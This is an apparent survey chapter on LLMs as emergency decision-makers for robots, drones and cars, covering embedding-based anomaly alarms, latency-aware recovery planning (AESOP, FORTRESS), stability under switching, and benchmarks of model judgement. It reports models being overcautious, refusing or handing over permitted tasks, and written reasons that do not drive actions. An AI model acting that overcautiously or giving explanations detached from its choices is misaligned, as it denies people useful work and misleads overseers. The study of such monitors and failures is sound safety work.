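The robot stores N descriptions of normal operation, such as lists of the objects its camera saw. An embedding model turns each description into a vector whose direction reflects the meaning of the text. For a new observation with vector e_t, the simplest anomaly score is

s(e_t) = −max_i (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 if they point the same way. The score is therefore −1 for a perfect match and higher when the closest stored observation is less similar. Most of the tests use the five closest observations instead of one.

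The software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. This threshold is the smallest value for which at least a fraction α of the normal observations score at or below τ, usually with α = 0.95. The software scores each stored observation only against the others, because each would match itself perfectly.

About 5% of normal observations will then cause false alarms. At ten checks a second, that would be one every two seconds if successive images were independent, but they are usually very similar. A false alarm slows the system somewhat, but if an alarm is missed, the LLM never receives a query.

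#### Planning for every possible reply

Engineers define several *recovery regions* in advance, each a safe set, such as a field where a drone can land. The LLM returns either the number of a region or "continue".

At each step, an MPC computes one normal plan and one recovery plan for each region under consideration. It minimises the cost of the normal plan, subject to four conditions:

- every plan starts from the current state, follows the motion model x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) and respects the limits on states and commands;
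- recovery plan i ends in region i within T steps;
- the normal plan and all recovery plans begin with the same command;
- all recovery plans have the same commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the LLM may take to reply.

The last condition accounts for latency. Which recovery the robot will need is unknown until the reply arrives, so the plans can separate only after that. Suppose the car can recover by stopping in its lane or by moving into the left lane, and K corresponds to 1.7 seconds. Holding a constant 30 m/s through the shared segment would make the stopping plan impossible, so the optimiser has to include some braking in that segment, even without a separate rule for slowing down.

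The system then works as follows:

1. In normal operation, it solves this problem afresh at every step and executes the first command of the normal plan.
2. When an alarm sounds, it fixes the list of recovery options and queries the LLM. At every further step, it reduces both K and T by one and executes the command that all plans share.
3. If the reply names a region, the robot follows the plan for that region. If the reply is "continue", it returns to normal operation.

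#### Why the options remain available

The proof is by induction. Suppose all four conditions hold at some step. The robot executes the first command, which every plan shares, so it is then following all the recovery plans at once. Removing that command from a recovery plan leaves a valid plan from the new state to the same region.

In normal operation, T does not shrink, so the proof adds a final command that keeps the robot inside the region. This guarantees that at least one recovery plan always exists, but not that several do, because after each step the old plans agree for one step fewer than the fourth condition requires. In the experiments, several options stayed available.

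After an alarm, K shrinks too, so the shortened plans meet the conditions exactly. If the reply arrives within K steps, every option that was available at the alarm is still available. The robot then reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm.

The proof shows that the robot will reach the region the LLM chose, even if the LLM chose the wrong one. It assumes an exact motion model and fixed constraints. In one real flight, the drone's own downwash, which the model left out, pushed it upward as it tried to land. A new obstacle can also invalidate the plans.

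#### What the tests found

The first tests used written lists of objects instead of images and covered a warehouse robot, a car and an air taxi. The air taxi test was the hardest and had 18,400 scenes. In that test, the small embedding model MPNet separated normal from unusual scenes with 93% accuracy. GPT-4 achieved 75% when it answered immediately and 86% when it wrote out its reasoning first. MPNet had an advantage because its stored observations covered nearly all the normal objects, while GPT-4 received only a description of the task.

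The slower LLM determined whether an unusual scene called for a recovery. Written reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy at this from 79% to 90%, which is a reason to wait for it. But in the drone experiment, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reply this way.

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a hazard appeared at a random moment and the LLM took 1.5 seconds to choose a recovery region.

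| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen region |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery plan only after the reply | 15% |
| Maintains recovery plans but ignores the reply time | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The theorem predicts AESOP's 100% when its assumptions hold. The second row is more informative. While the LLM was answering, that planner kept flying towards its goal and replaced its plans for the grass fields with plans for other regions. The LLM then named a field that the drone could no longer reach, and the drone crash-landed. However, the test did not include the most obvious alternative for a drone, hovering until the reply arrives. AESOP's planning is more valuable for machines that cannot stop quickly or safely, such as a car on a motorway.

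In Sinha and colleagues' flights with a real drone, the object detector and MPNet together ran at 18.8 Hz on a small onboard computer. The full control loop ran at about 10 Hz, with GPT-3.5 Turbo answering over the network. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the drone diverted to a second spot, and when both spots were occupied, it went to a holding zone. When an unfamiliar keyboard lay on the floor, it slowed down, waited for the model's reply and then landed as planned. These few scenarios show that the parts work together, but not how often they would fail.

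In the CARLA driving simulator, Sinha and colleagues tested only the alarm. The unusual scenes included a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a lorry carrying traffic lights. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unusual scenes detected and the share of normal scenes passed. Mistral, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, reached 95% after the researchers corrected the list of objects, but at most 70% with the object detector's actual output. They attribute the errors to CARLA's artificial images, which differ from the photographs used to train the detector.

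The accuracy and speed figures also come from different models. Even with corrected lists, MPNet reached only 82% accuracy in CARLA, while Mistral took 0.32 seconds per check on the drone's computer.

### When the reply is late

AESOP's guarantee holds only if the language model replies within K steps. Sinha and colleagues set this limit for the real drone by timing 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The replies took 3.1 seconds on average, and 95% arrived within 4.3 seconds, which they used as the limit. About one reply in twenty should arrive too late. None did in the flights, but these involved few queries. A larger K would lower the risk but force the robot to slow down more, and it might leave fewer possible recoveries.

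In *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026), an LLM gives instructions to a human driver. The deadline for each reply is the longest of 300 measured reply times, and a separate routine handles missed deadlines. Even if conditions stay the same, the next reply has a 1 in 301 chance of taking longer than that. Conditions may also change. In one run of the humanoid robot without software that reuses earlier computation, the median reply time rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it, as the conversation grew longer.

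A default choice at the deadline removes most of this risk. AESOP could easily have one, because every recovery plan is still possible when K runs out. The software could then commit to a plan that engineers selected in advance. Sinha and colleagues leave this for future work.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses such a default for ships. After an alert, a vision-language model picks from numbered manoeuvres drawn on a camera image. The software fixes each manoeuvre to a position on the map at the time of the alert, so its number still refers to the same place when the reply arrives. When researchers query the model several times and no answer has a strict majority, the ship holds its position. Holding position is often safe for a slow ship, but stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous.

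### Reasoning before the alarm

The slow reasoning can also happen before anything goes wrong. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) do this with a system called FORTRESS. During normal operation, it identifies places to go and hazards to avoid, so that after an alarm it only has to compute a path.

The system finds places to go by sending a camera image to Molmo, an open vision-language model, with a request such as "point to empty, horizontal building roofs". Molmo returns points in the image, which the software converts into three-dimensional positions and stores. A query takes about 5.8 seconds. Some of the points are unsafe, for example because people are nearby, so later steps have to check them.

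To find hazards, another model lists general types of failure for the surroundings, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". An embedding model turns each type φ into a vector e_φ. The distance between a description with vector e and this type is

d(e, e_φ) = 1 − (e · e_φ) / (‖e‖ ‖e_φ‖).

The software then uses descriptions of safe scenes to set a threshold Δ_φ. This is the largest distance for which at least a fraction 1 − α of the safe descriptions lie at least that far from the failure type. The danger at a position x is

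θ_φ(x) = Δ_φ − d(e(x), e_φ),

where e(x) represents the objects near x. A positive value means that these objects are closer to the failure type than almost all safe scenes are. For a walking robot, a ladder may be acceptable, while a person on a ladder is close to "Worker Injury". The errors of the separate thresholds can add up. If each of ten thresholds wrongly rejects 1% of safe scenes, together they may reject up to 10%.

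After an alarm, the planner looks for a path that minimises the greatest danger at any point:

minimise, over all paths, max_h max_x θ_h(x).

Here h covers all failure types as well as ordinary collisions. The path must start at the robot's position, obey its motion model, and reach and stay near one of the stored places. Engineers call this *reach-avoid planning*. Taking the maximum keeps a long, harmless stretch from offsetting a few seconds beside a fire. If even the best path has a positive maximum, the planner tries another goal.

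#### Accuracy and speed

Ganai and colleagues compared their danger scores with two OpenAI reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini, which judged each scene directly. The boat and car scenes were synthetic text, while the walking robot's scenes came from a real room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the embedding models they tested.

| Method | Boat | Car | Walking robot |
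|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% |

The best version of FORTRESS beat both reasoning models in every setting, but it used a different embedding model each time. A designer has to pick one beforehand, and none of the three beat o3-mini in all settings. Balanced accuracy also gives missed hazards and false alarms equal weight. On the walking robot's scenes, o4-mini detected every hazard but rejected 30% of the safe scenes, while Qwen2 detected 82% of the hazards and rejected only 2% of the safe scenes.

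FORTRESS has a much clearer advantage in speed. Its danger check took 0.011 seconds on the drone, while o3-mini took an average of 3.2 seconds to reply and o4-mini took 2.7. But the path planner took another 1.28 seconds on average. At 30 m/s, the car would cover 39 m of its 45 m margin during these two steps, so the machine still needs a way to stay safe while it waits.

In the CARLA simulator, a drone had to land on a roof in a city where some roofs held people, fire engines or traffic cones. FORTRESS produced a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. A planner based on AESOP had the same goals but avoided only physical collisions, and it flew the drone into dangerous areas such as a rooftop party. Another planner kept 4 m away from every detected object and often found no path. A real drone also used FORTRESS to choose landing roofs and avoid hazards such as a burning building.

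Advance preparation can become outdated. A roof may fill with people after Molmo has marked it as empty, so in the simulation the system checked again as the drone approached and replanned if necessary. Moving goals are harder, because a gap in the left lane that the model found ten seconds ago may no longer exist. Merging into moving traffic is one of the options in the running example, but Ganai and colleagues leave it for future work. The system may also miss a hazard unlike any of the anticipated failure types.

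#### Giving an early decision an expiry date

Qiu and Schotten also ask for decisions early, but each decision lapses under stated conditions. An LLM chooses among predicted futures, such as keeping the lane while the car ahead brakes hard. It returns an action, how long that action stays valid, a fallback action and conditions that ordinary software can check. For example, the plan might require a gap of at least 12 m ahead, or end if time to collision falls below 2 seconds.

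Effective lag is the total time of the model calls minus H, the period for which a decision may remain in force. With GPT-5.4 mini, this lag was 3.07 seconds for H = 1 second, about zero for H = 4 seconds and −7.79 seconds for H = 12 seconds. The calls took about 4 seconds in every case, so the lag fell only because each decision was used for longer. The car's average speed also fell from 73 to 50 km/h as H increased.

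There were no collisions, but each setting had only ten episodes of 20 steps, and the cars that queried a model at every step did not crash either. The expiry conditions must also suit the vehicle's speed, because a limit of 2 seconds would be too long for the car in the running example.

### A model of slow, missing and wrong answers

In the general model of Du and Chan, the low-level controller holds the LLM's latest answer constant until a new one arrives. They write that answer as

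θ(t_k) = θ*(t_k) + δ(t_k),

where θ* is the ideal answer and δ is the error. This lets them match the weaknesses of an LLM to problems that engineers already know from control over unreliable networks.

| Problem with the LLM | Equivalent in control theory | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| A slow reply | Delay | The target speed suits the traffic of 1.7 seconds ago |
| A failed call | Dropout, meaning a lost message | The previous target speed remains in force |
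| A plausible but wrong answer | Disturbance, meaning an unwanted influence on the plant | The target is 25 m/s when 20 m/s would be right |
| A limited set of answers | Quantisation, meaning rounding | The ideal target is 22 m/s, but only 20 and 25 are available |

Software can usually tell that a reply is missing, but a wrong answer looks the same as a correct one. Engineers deal with disturbances through *input-to-state stability*. Let e(t) be the plant's deviation from its ideal behaviour and D the largest disturbance. The plant has this property if

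‖e(t)‖ ≤ β(‖e(0)‖, t) + γ(D).

The first term represents the initial deviation and fades over time. The second depends only on the size of the disturbance and is zero if there is none.

Take a speed controller with acceleration 0.5 × (θ − v), where v is the speed and θ the target. If the ideal target is 20 m/s and the LLM is never wrong by more than 2 m/s, then

|v(t) − 20| ≤ |v(0) − 20| e^(−0.5t) + 2.

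A car that starts at 30 m/s will be within 2.5 m/s of the ideal speed after six seconds. If the LLM could be wrong by 10 m/s, then by the same reasoning the car could stay at 30 m/s indefinitely. The system would still be mathematically stable, but not necessarily safe.

Du and Chan generalise this to any plant that is input-to-state stable with ideal answers. If the LLM's error is bounded, the plant stays within some distance of its ideal behaviour, and that distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² and the ideal target speed falls at the same rate. A target speed that took 1.7 seconds to produce and then stays in force for 2 seconds will be about 11 m/s too high by the end.

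Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" because each system would have to establish the conditions for its own controller, errors and call times. The bound on the error is the hardest condition to establish. They assume a function p for which P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ p(ε), but nobody knows p for a real LLM. A model can be confident and wrong, so its own probabilities are not a reliable measure of its error rate. Methods such as conformal prediction, which calibrates uncertainty on past cases, can give statistical guarantees, but none gives a bound that holds for all inputs.

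Even knowing the probability of an excessive error would offer limited protection over a long drive. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exceeds the permitted error and the car queries the model every two seconds. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such answer in an hour is 83%.

### How switching can destabilise a stable plant

Two controllers that can each bring a plant to rest may still make it unstable when control switches between them. One may reduce the position error while temporarily increasing the speed error, and the other may do the reverse. Badly timed switches can repeat the harmful part of each response and cut off the helpful part. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) notes that the plant's deviation from rest can then grow without limit, and that a minimum time between switches, called the *dwell time*, can sometimes prevent this.

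Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, calculate the necessary time for an AI agent that chooses between controllers. They assign each controller a measure V of how far the plant is from its target. While a controller is active, its V falls at a rate of at least γ. At a switch, the new controller's V may be up to ν times as large for the same state. After N switches in t seconds,

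V(t) ≤ ν^N e^(−γt) V(0).

The bound shrinks over time if the average time between switches exceeds ln ν / γ. If ν = 2 and γ = 0.5 per second, the average must exceed about 1.4 seconds. Switching every second multiplies the bound by 2e^(−0.5) ≈ 1.21 each time, so it grows, while switching every two seconds multiplies it by 2e^(−1) ≈ 0.74, so it shrinks.

Delay lengthens this time. Eslami and Yu replace γ with γ − bτ, where τ is the longest total delay and b is the plant's sensitivity to it. If delay reduces the rate from 0.5 to 0.3 per second, the minimum average time between switches rises to 2.3 seconds, so stability is no longer guaranteed if the model switches every two seconds. A slow model should therefore switch less often than a fast one. Adjusting a controller's settings during operation reduces the rate in a similar way.

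For a simple simulation with two stable controllers and no LLM, the formula gave a minimum of 1.30 seconds without delay. The simulated system became unstable at about 1.2 seconds, and longer delays raised the limit.

LLMs often change actions in driving tests. When Qiu and Schotten queried models once a second, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its action in 38% of steps and GPT-5.4 mini in 21.5%. Their early-decision system reduced GPT-5.4 mini's rate to 9% but raised Qwen3-235B's from 17% to 39%. In highway-env, the actions only change the targets of the same low-level controllers, so frequent changes may only make the ride uncomfortable. Switching is more dangerous when the LLM selects among entirely different controllers.

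Eslami and Yu suggest *hysteresis*, so that the software switches controllers only on clear evidence. It calculates a score η, switches to controller 1 when η ≥ h and to controller 2 when η ≤ −h, and otherwise keeps the current controller. If η changes by at most M per second, consecutive switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart.

This works for a score that varies smoothly with the state of the plant. An LLM's answer may change because of random sampling or a small difference in wording, even if that state has hardly changed. A timer that blocks further switches for a fixed period would be more dependable. It would need an exception for emergencies. The theory permits this because its condition applies to the average over time and allows a limited number of extra switches.

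The remaining difficulty is finding the constants for a real system. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that this may be hard when an LLM makes the decisions, and Du and Chan found that researchers have largely not analysed stability across switches triggered by LLMs. A safety filter can keep the plant in the safe set despite poor switching if its own assumptions hold. But each handover to a backup controller and back is also a switch, so engineers must include these handovers in the same calculation.

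## Reasons to trust a decision in a situation never seen before

Nobody can test an LLM in advance on a situation nobody has foreseen, so the main argument for trusting its decision there is the breadth of its training. Something new to the car's own software, like the truck full of cones, may be familiar to a model trained on a large part of what people have written.

The argument has three premises. In the running example, a car at 30 m/s approaches an unrecognised object 120 m ahead.

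1. The description is correct. If the object is a block of concrete, the model must not receive, or see, a cardboard box.
2. The model has the relevant knowledge, here that a car can hit an empty box with little harm but not a block of concrete.
3. The model applies that knowledge to this machine, which needs 75 m to stop, may have a lorry close behind and offers only five actions.

Broad training directly supports only the second premise, but a sound decision requires all three. Even if each premise held in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones did, the decision would be sound only about 73% of the time.

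### Current models in robot emergencies

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested sixteen models on 1,632 decisions a robot might face in homes, workplaces and public places. The model saw one image in 1,092 tasks and a sequence of two to eight frames in the other 540. It had to choose a type of response: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, or proceed under stated safety constraints. The sequence tasks added two more options, recovering from a failure without help and calling a human. The model also had to explain the risk and propose the next action. GPT-5 graded the explanations and actions against reference answers that experts had reviewed.

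The table shows the share of tasks in which a model had passed each stage and all earlier ones.

| Stage passed | Claude Opus 5.5, images | Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | GPT-6 Astra, images | GPT-6 Astra, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right type of response | 72.6% | 72.4% | 70.6% | 72.6% |
| Risk understood | 69.6% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 65.6% |
| Workable action proposed | 56.1% | 61.5% | 55.8% | 57.2% |

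When Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response to an image, it passed the risk check 96% of the time. This supports the second premise, although the figure excludes tasks where it chose wrongly, and the test waives the risk check when the right answer is to proceed. Opus 5.5 was less reliable at applying this knowledge. In sequences that called for safety constraints, it proposed an inadequate action or inadequate constraints in 20% of the cases where it had recognised both the need and the risk. GPT-6 Astra did so in 27%.

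Only a small part of the gap arises because some tasks have no single right answer. Three other experts labelled a sample of 320 tasks without seeing the reference, and their majority vote matched the reference's type of response in 94% of image tasks and 92% of sequences.

Most of the mistakes were on the cautious side. When the right response to an image was to proceed, Opus 5.5 chose something more restrictive 49% of the time. When the task called for refusal, clarification or constraints, it simply proceeded less than 5% of the time. In the sequences, it handed control to a human in 22% of the failures that the robot could have fixed, and kept control in about 9% of those that needed a human. Training can make a model more cautious still. After Cui and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on safety examples, its complete decisions on sequences rose from 13% to 27%, but its unnecessary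 handovers rose from 7% to 56%.

The test used generated video, and no robot carried out the actions. Some tasks also gave the answer away in the instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, got 32% of the image tasks completely right with the instruction alone, compared with 50% when it also had the image. The hazards, such as a blade pointing at someone or liquid near electrical equipment, are familiar ones in new scenes. This is a fair test of the argument from broad training, because a model should succeed in such cases if that argument is right.

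Results from ordinary robot tasks are more favourable. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), current models controlled robots without task-specific training and failed mainly at grasping objects, rarely at choosing what to do. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four models steer a real Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a car park. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. Both results support leaving movement to a conventional controller. Neither study tests emergencies, where the right choice may be to hold back.

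### Whether the model sees what is happening

The first premise looks weakest in video of real roads. For *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 dashcam clips of rare events in 88 categories, about half of them without a collision. They showed 25 models 16 frames from each clip. Another language model judged whether each answer identified the cause of the event, the road users responsible and the timing. Its verdicts agreed closely with human ones.

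GPT-5, the best model tested, flagged something unusual or dangerous in 97.8% of clips, but every clip contained a rare event, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. GPT-5's explanation was correct in only 46.5% of clips. When the prompt asked only for a detailed description, without hinting at danger, its description captured the event in 31.2%.

Models overlooked hazards, invented vehicles and described collisions as near misses. Having too few frames of the event accounted for only part of the problem. For 823 clips in which the event was brief, taking all 16 frames from the event raised GPT-5's share of correct explanations from 47.4% to 51.4%. Seven models with extra training on driving data did worse than most general models, though all seven were small.

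GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may recognize more. A wrong explanation does not always lead to a wrong manoeuvre, since braking is often right whichever car caused the trouble. But choosing whether to brake for an object or drive over it requires identifying the object. An action selector that gets its description of the scene from separate perception software avoids some of these errors but is subject to that software's errors.

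### Eight models and 1,000 near misses

Researchers can also assume the first premise and test only the decision. In *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making*, Gan, Dao and Zettsu (2025) tested language models on 1,000 near misses from a Japanese collection of dashcam recordings, spread evenly over seven types of conflict. Software captioned each event, and the researchers checked the captions by hand. Each model then chose one of eight evasive manoeuvres, such as emergency braking or braking while steering left. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the driver had done.

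The eight models were open and released between 2023 and early 2025. All of them chose zero-shot from the caption alone, and the five best also chose after being told the type of conflict.

| Model | Caption only | Caption and type of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 84.5% | – |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 85.0% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.7% | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 91.3% | 91.4% |
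| Gemma 2 27B | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7% | 94.1% |

The study calls these figures micro-accuracy, meaning the share of all events answered correctly. Naming the conflict helped Llama 3.3 answer only four more events out of 1,000 correctly. Its accuracy was lowest for conflicts with an oncoming vehicle, at 87%, and highest for conflicts with a vehicle ahead, at 99%.

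This is a good result for models of that age, which read each description once and had no training for the task. It is hard to say how good, because Gan and colleagues give no score for a rule that always answers "emergency braking". Such a rule would also do well if most of the drivers braked, and the 84.5% scored by the small Mistral 7B suggests that many events were easy. Each recording also runs for five seconds after the critical moment, so a caption may contain hints of how the driver responded.

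#### Agreement with a driver and safety

The driver's manoeuvre deserves some weight because it worked at least once. But another manoeuvre might have worked as well or better and would still count as wrong in the test. The driver may also have caused the near miss by following too closely, in which case the safest decision would have been to drop back several seconds earlier. RESPOND's test on recorded cut-ins used nearly the opposite standard, since its experts could credit the system for departing from what the driver did.

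An answer that matches the driver's can also be dangerous. "Emergency braking" is the same answer whether the lorry behind is 10 m or 100 m away, and a caption may not mention the lorry. The drivers also reacted within moments, whereas the test ignored how long the models took. Even with the type of conflict stated, Llama 3.3 agreed with the driver in 941 events and disagreed in 59, and nobody knows how many answers in either group would have led to a crash.

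#### What past cases added

Gan and colleagues then stored 900 of the events as past cases and tested five models on the other 100. For each new event, software retrieved one, three or five stored cases of the same conflict type with similar captions and put them in the prompt. With five similar cases, Qwen2.5 rose from 87% to 90%, a gain of three events. More cases generally helped, but DeepSeek-R1 got worse as the number grew.

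Giving a model a single case picked at random often lowered its accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93% to 80%. An unprecedented situation has few close matches in any memory of past cases, so retrieval helps least there and may mislead the model. A system that retrieves cases should be able to return none when nothing is similar enough.

### Safe because slow

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as drivers in highway-env, the simulator used in the running example, with the same five actions. At each step the model received four numbers: its own speed and the time to collision in the left, centre and right lanes. The paper compared the models with a driver trained by reinforcement learning. Each entry covers 100 episodes and gives the share without a collision, followed by average speed.

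| Driver | Motorway | Motorway, simplified simulation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 89%, 26.8 m/s | 79%, 26.4 m/s | 73%, 27.4 m/s |
| Qwen3-14B | 87%, 22.3 m/s | 72%, 22.6 m/s | 31%, 25.6 m/s |
| Gemma3-12B | 91%, 20.7 m/s | 94%, 20.5 m/s | 75%, 21.4 m/s |

Gemma3-12B had the best safety record and never changed lane. It drove close to the minimum of 20 m/s, although its instructions were to aim for about 30 m/s when safe. In this simulator, faster cars soon pull ahead of a slow one, so it has little nearby traffic to collide with. In one probe, the time to collision was 1 second in the car's own lane and 4 seconds in the right lane. Changing lane was the recommended action in the prompt for such a case, but both models chose SLOWER.

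Anvar and colleagues also used the models only during training, to score each of the reinforcement learner's actions, so the finished driver ran without an LLM. The result depended on which model scored the actions. When the model's score and the simulator's reward had equal weight, the driver trained with Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 99% of motorway episodes at 22.6 m/s, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B avoided them in 57% at 27.8 m/s.

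The models are small, and four numbers give them little chance to use any knowledge of cones, fires or falling loads, so the study is weak evidence against the argument from broad training. It is stronger evidence that a collision rate reported without speed can be misleading, because a model that is slow and overly cautious can appear to have good judgement.

### From a stated action to a movement

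*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) examined the third premise on 1,000 recorded scenes with closed roads, accidents, bad weather and other rare conditions. Ten models each described their planned steering and acceleration in words, then produced a path. The description and the path disagreed in at least one respect in 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model.

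The researchers then ignored the path and converted the stated actions into motion with a simple model of how a car moves. They scored both versions on a scale where 0 is a crash, 4 is reasonable driving that ignores the route instruction, and 10 is driving like an expert.

| Model | Score of its own path | Score of its stated actions | Stated actions better, when the scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|
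| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6% |
| Alpamayo 2, a driving model | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9% |

The stated actions scored higher than the paths for eight of the ten models. Wagner and colleagues see this as support for designs in which a language model names the action and conventional software carries it out. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which were also the best planners in the test. Converting actions into motion itself lowers scores, since even the expert's actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion. The general models' stated actions scored about 4, which is still far from expert. The scenes were recordings, so other road users could not react.

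### What small tests can show

Suppose a system makes n independent decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 decisions the bound is 1.0%. Wang and colleagues' GPT-4 system made just over 300 decisions without a collision, but in only five episodes. Decisions within an episode share the same traffic, and a gap that makes one lane change easy makes the next one easier. If only the episodes are independent, n is 5 and the bound is 45%. The appropriate bound lies between these two figures, and calculating it requires knowing how strongly the decisions depend on one another.

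| Independent trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million decisions therefore takes about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. A car that makes a decision every two seconds produces 3 million in under 1,700 hours, but nearly all of them are routine. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 met one unfamiliar situation a month, the fleet would take 250 years to meet 3 million of them.

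A model that answers one prompt safely every time may still choose badly when the situation changes. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of four directions to take in a burning building, repeating each prompt 100 times per model. On the easy version, all five language models chose the exit every time. The hard version mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 still chose the exit all 100 times, and GPT-4o did 98 times. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit only 67 times and sent people to the documents 32 times, while the small Llama-3-8B chose the exit 46 times.

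Han and colleagues give a 95% interval of 96.4 to 100% for a perfect score over 100 answers. That interval describes the model's answers to one prompt at one setting. As evidence about fires in general, the 100 answers are closer to a single trial, and the results on the easy version show that a perfect score on one prompt is a weak guide to the score on the next.

Small tests are much better at finding faults than at showing that a model is reliable. If a model fails in 10% of situations, a test of 29 independent situations has a 95% chance of exposing a failure, and one bad answer proves that failure is possible. A test without failures, however, is evidence only about situations like those tested. The same limit applies to AESOP's 90% accuracy and FORTRESS's best accuracy of 97%, because researchers had to think of each scene first.

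### Confidence and agreement

Because direct evidence is scarce, designers look for signs in the model's answer that the decision is reliable. The simplest sign is the model's confidence, either a number it writes or the probability it assigns to each option. Confidence is informative if the model is *calibrated*, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Checking this requires many cases with known answers, and good calibration on familiar situations such as lane changes may not carry over to unfamiliar ones such as burning roofs.

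Another sign that a decision can be trusted is agreement among repeated answers. In a method called *self-consistency*, the software asks the model the same question several times and takes the majority answer. By Han and colleagues' figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a 67% chance of naming the exit, and a majority of five such answers would name it about 80% of the time. Llama-3-8B has a 46% chance, which voting would lower to about 43%. Voting strengthens a model's existing tendency to be right or wrong, and in a new situation nobody knows which tendency it has.

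Repeated samples also share the same input, so a mislabelled object can cause errors in all of them, and in the verdict of a second LLM acting as judge. A unanimous answer is therefore only a weak reason to proceed, but a split between IDLE and SLOWER is a good reason to slow down.

### Written reasons

An engineer can read a model's reasons and notice a mistake, such as a mention of a lorry that is not there. But the reasons count as evidence for the decision only if they influence it. Wagner and colleagues tested this on four driving models by hiding the reasoning from the part that computes the path, or leaving it out. The models' scores hardly changed, and three improved slightly. The researchers also made the two Alpamayo models' reasoning more random until it was nonsense, and the paths remained largely sensible.

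Those models compute their paths from images as well as text, so their paths may not depend on the reasons they have written. A language model that names its action after writing out its reasons may depend on them more. GPT-4 was more accurate in AESOP when it reasoned first, which shows that reasoning helped on average but doesn't show that any particular explanation caused a choice.

*CARE Drive* (2026) offers a more direct test. It gives a model the same scene with and without explicit reasons to consider, repeating each version 30 times, to see whether the reasons change the decision. The paper applied the test to three GPT-4.1 models from 2025. A designer could do the same with the running example by changing only "concrete" to "cardboard". If the action stays the same, the model's explanation about the object did not affect its choice.

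### Conformal prediction and asking for help

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's confidence into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that applies the method to language models that plan for robots. In the simplest case of a single decision, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect n calibration cases in which they know the correct action. For each case i, they record rᵢ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the correct action).
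2. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the n values. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. In a new case, the software keeps every action in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The guarantee is

P(the correct action is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new case's r is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and whenever it is, the correct action passes the threshold. The proof does not require the model's confidence to be calibrated.

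With 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest value. Suppose q is 0.8, so the software keeps actions with at least 20% confidence. If the model gives IDLE 50% and SLOWER 35%, both stay in the set, and the car should ask for help. With only 1.5 seconds of margin, no person could respond in time, so the rule layer has to act.

#### Why an unseen situation breaks the guarantee

The calibration cases are by definition situations that somebody has seen. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later method for robot planners, explicitly assumes that calibration and test missions come from the same distribution. A situation that resembles none of the calibration cases is not exchangeable with them.

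The guarantee is also an average over all decisions, so it can hold overall and still fail in every unfamiliar situation. If 1% of a car's decisions concern unfamiliar situations, the sets could miss the right action in all of them and still meet a 95% guarantee.

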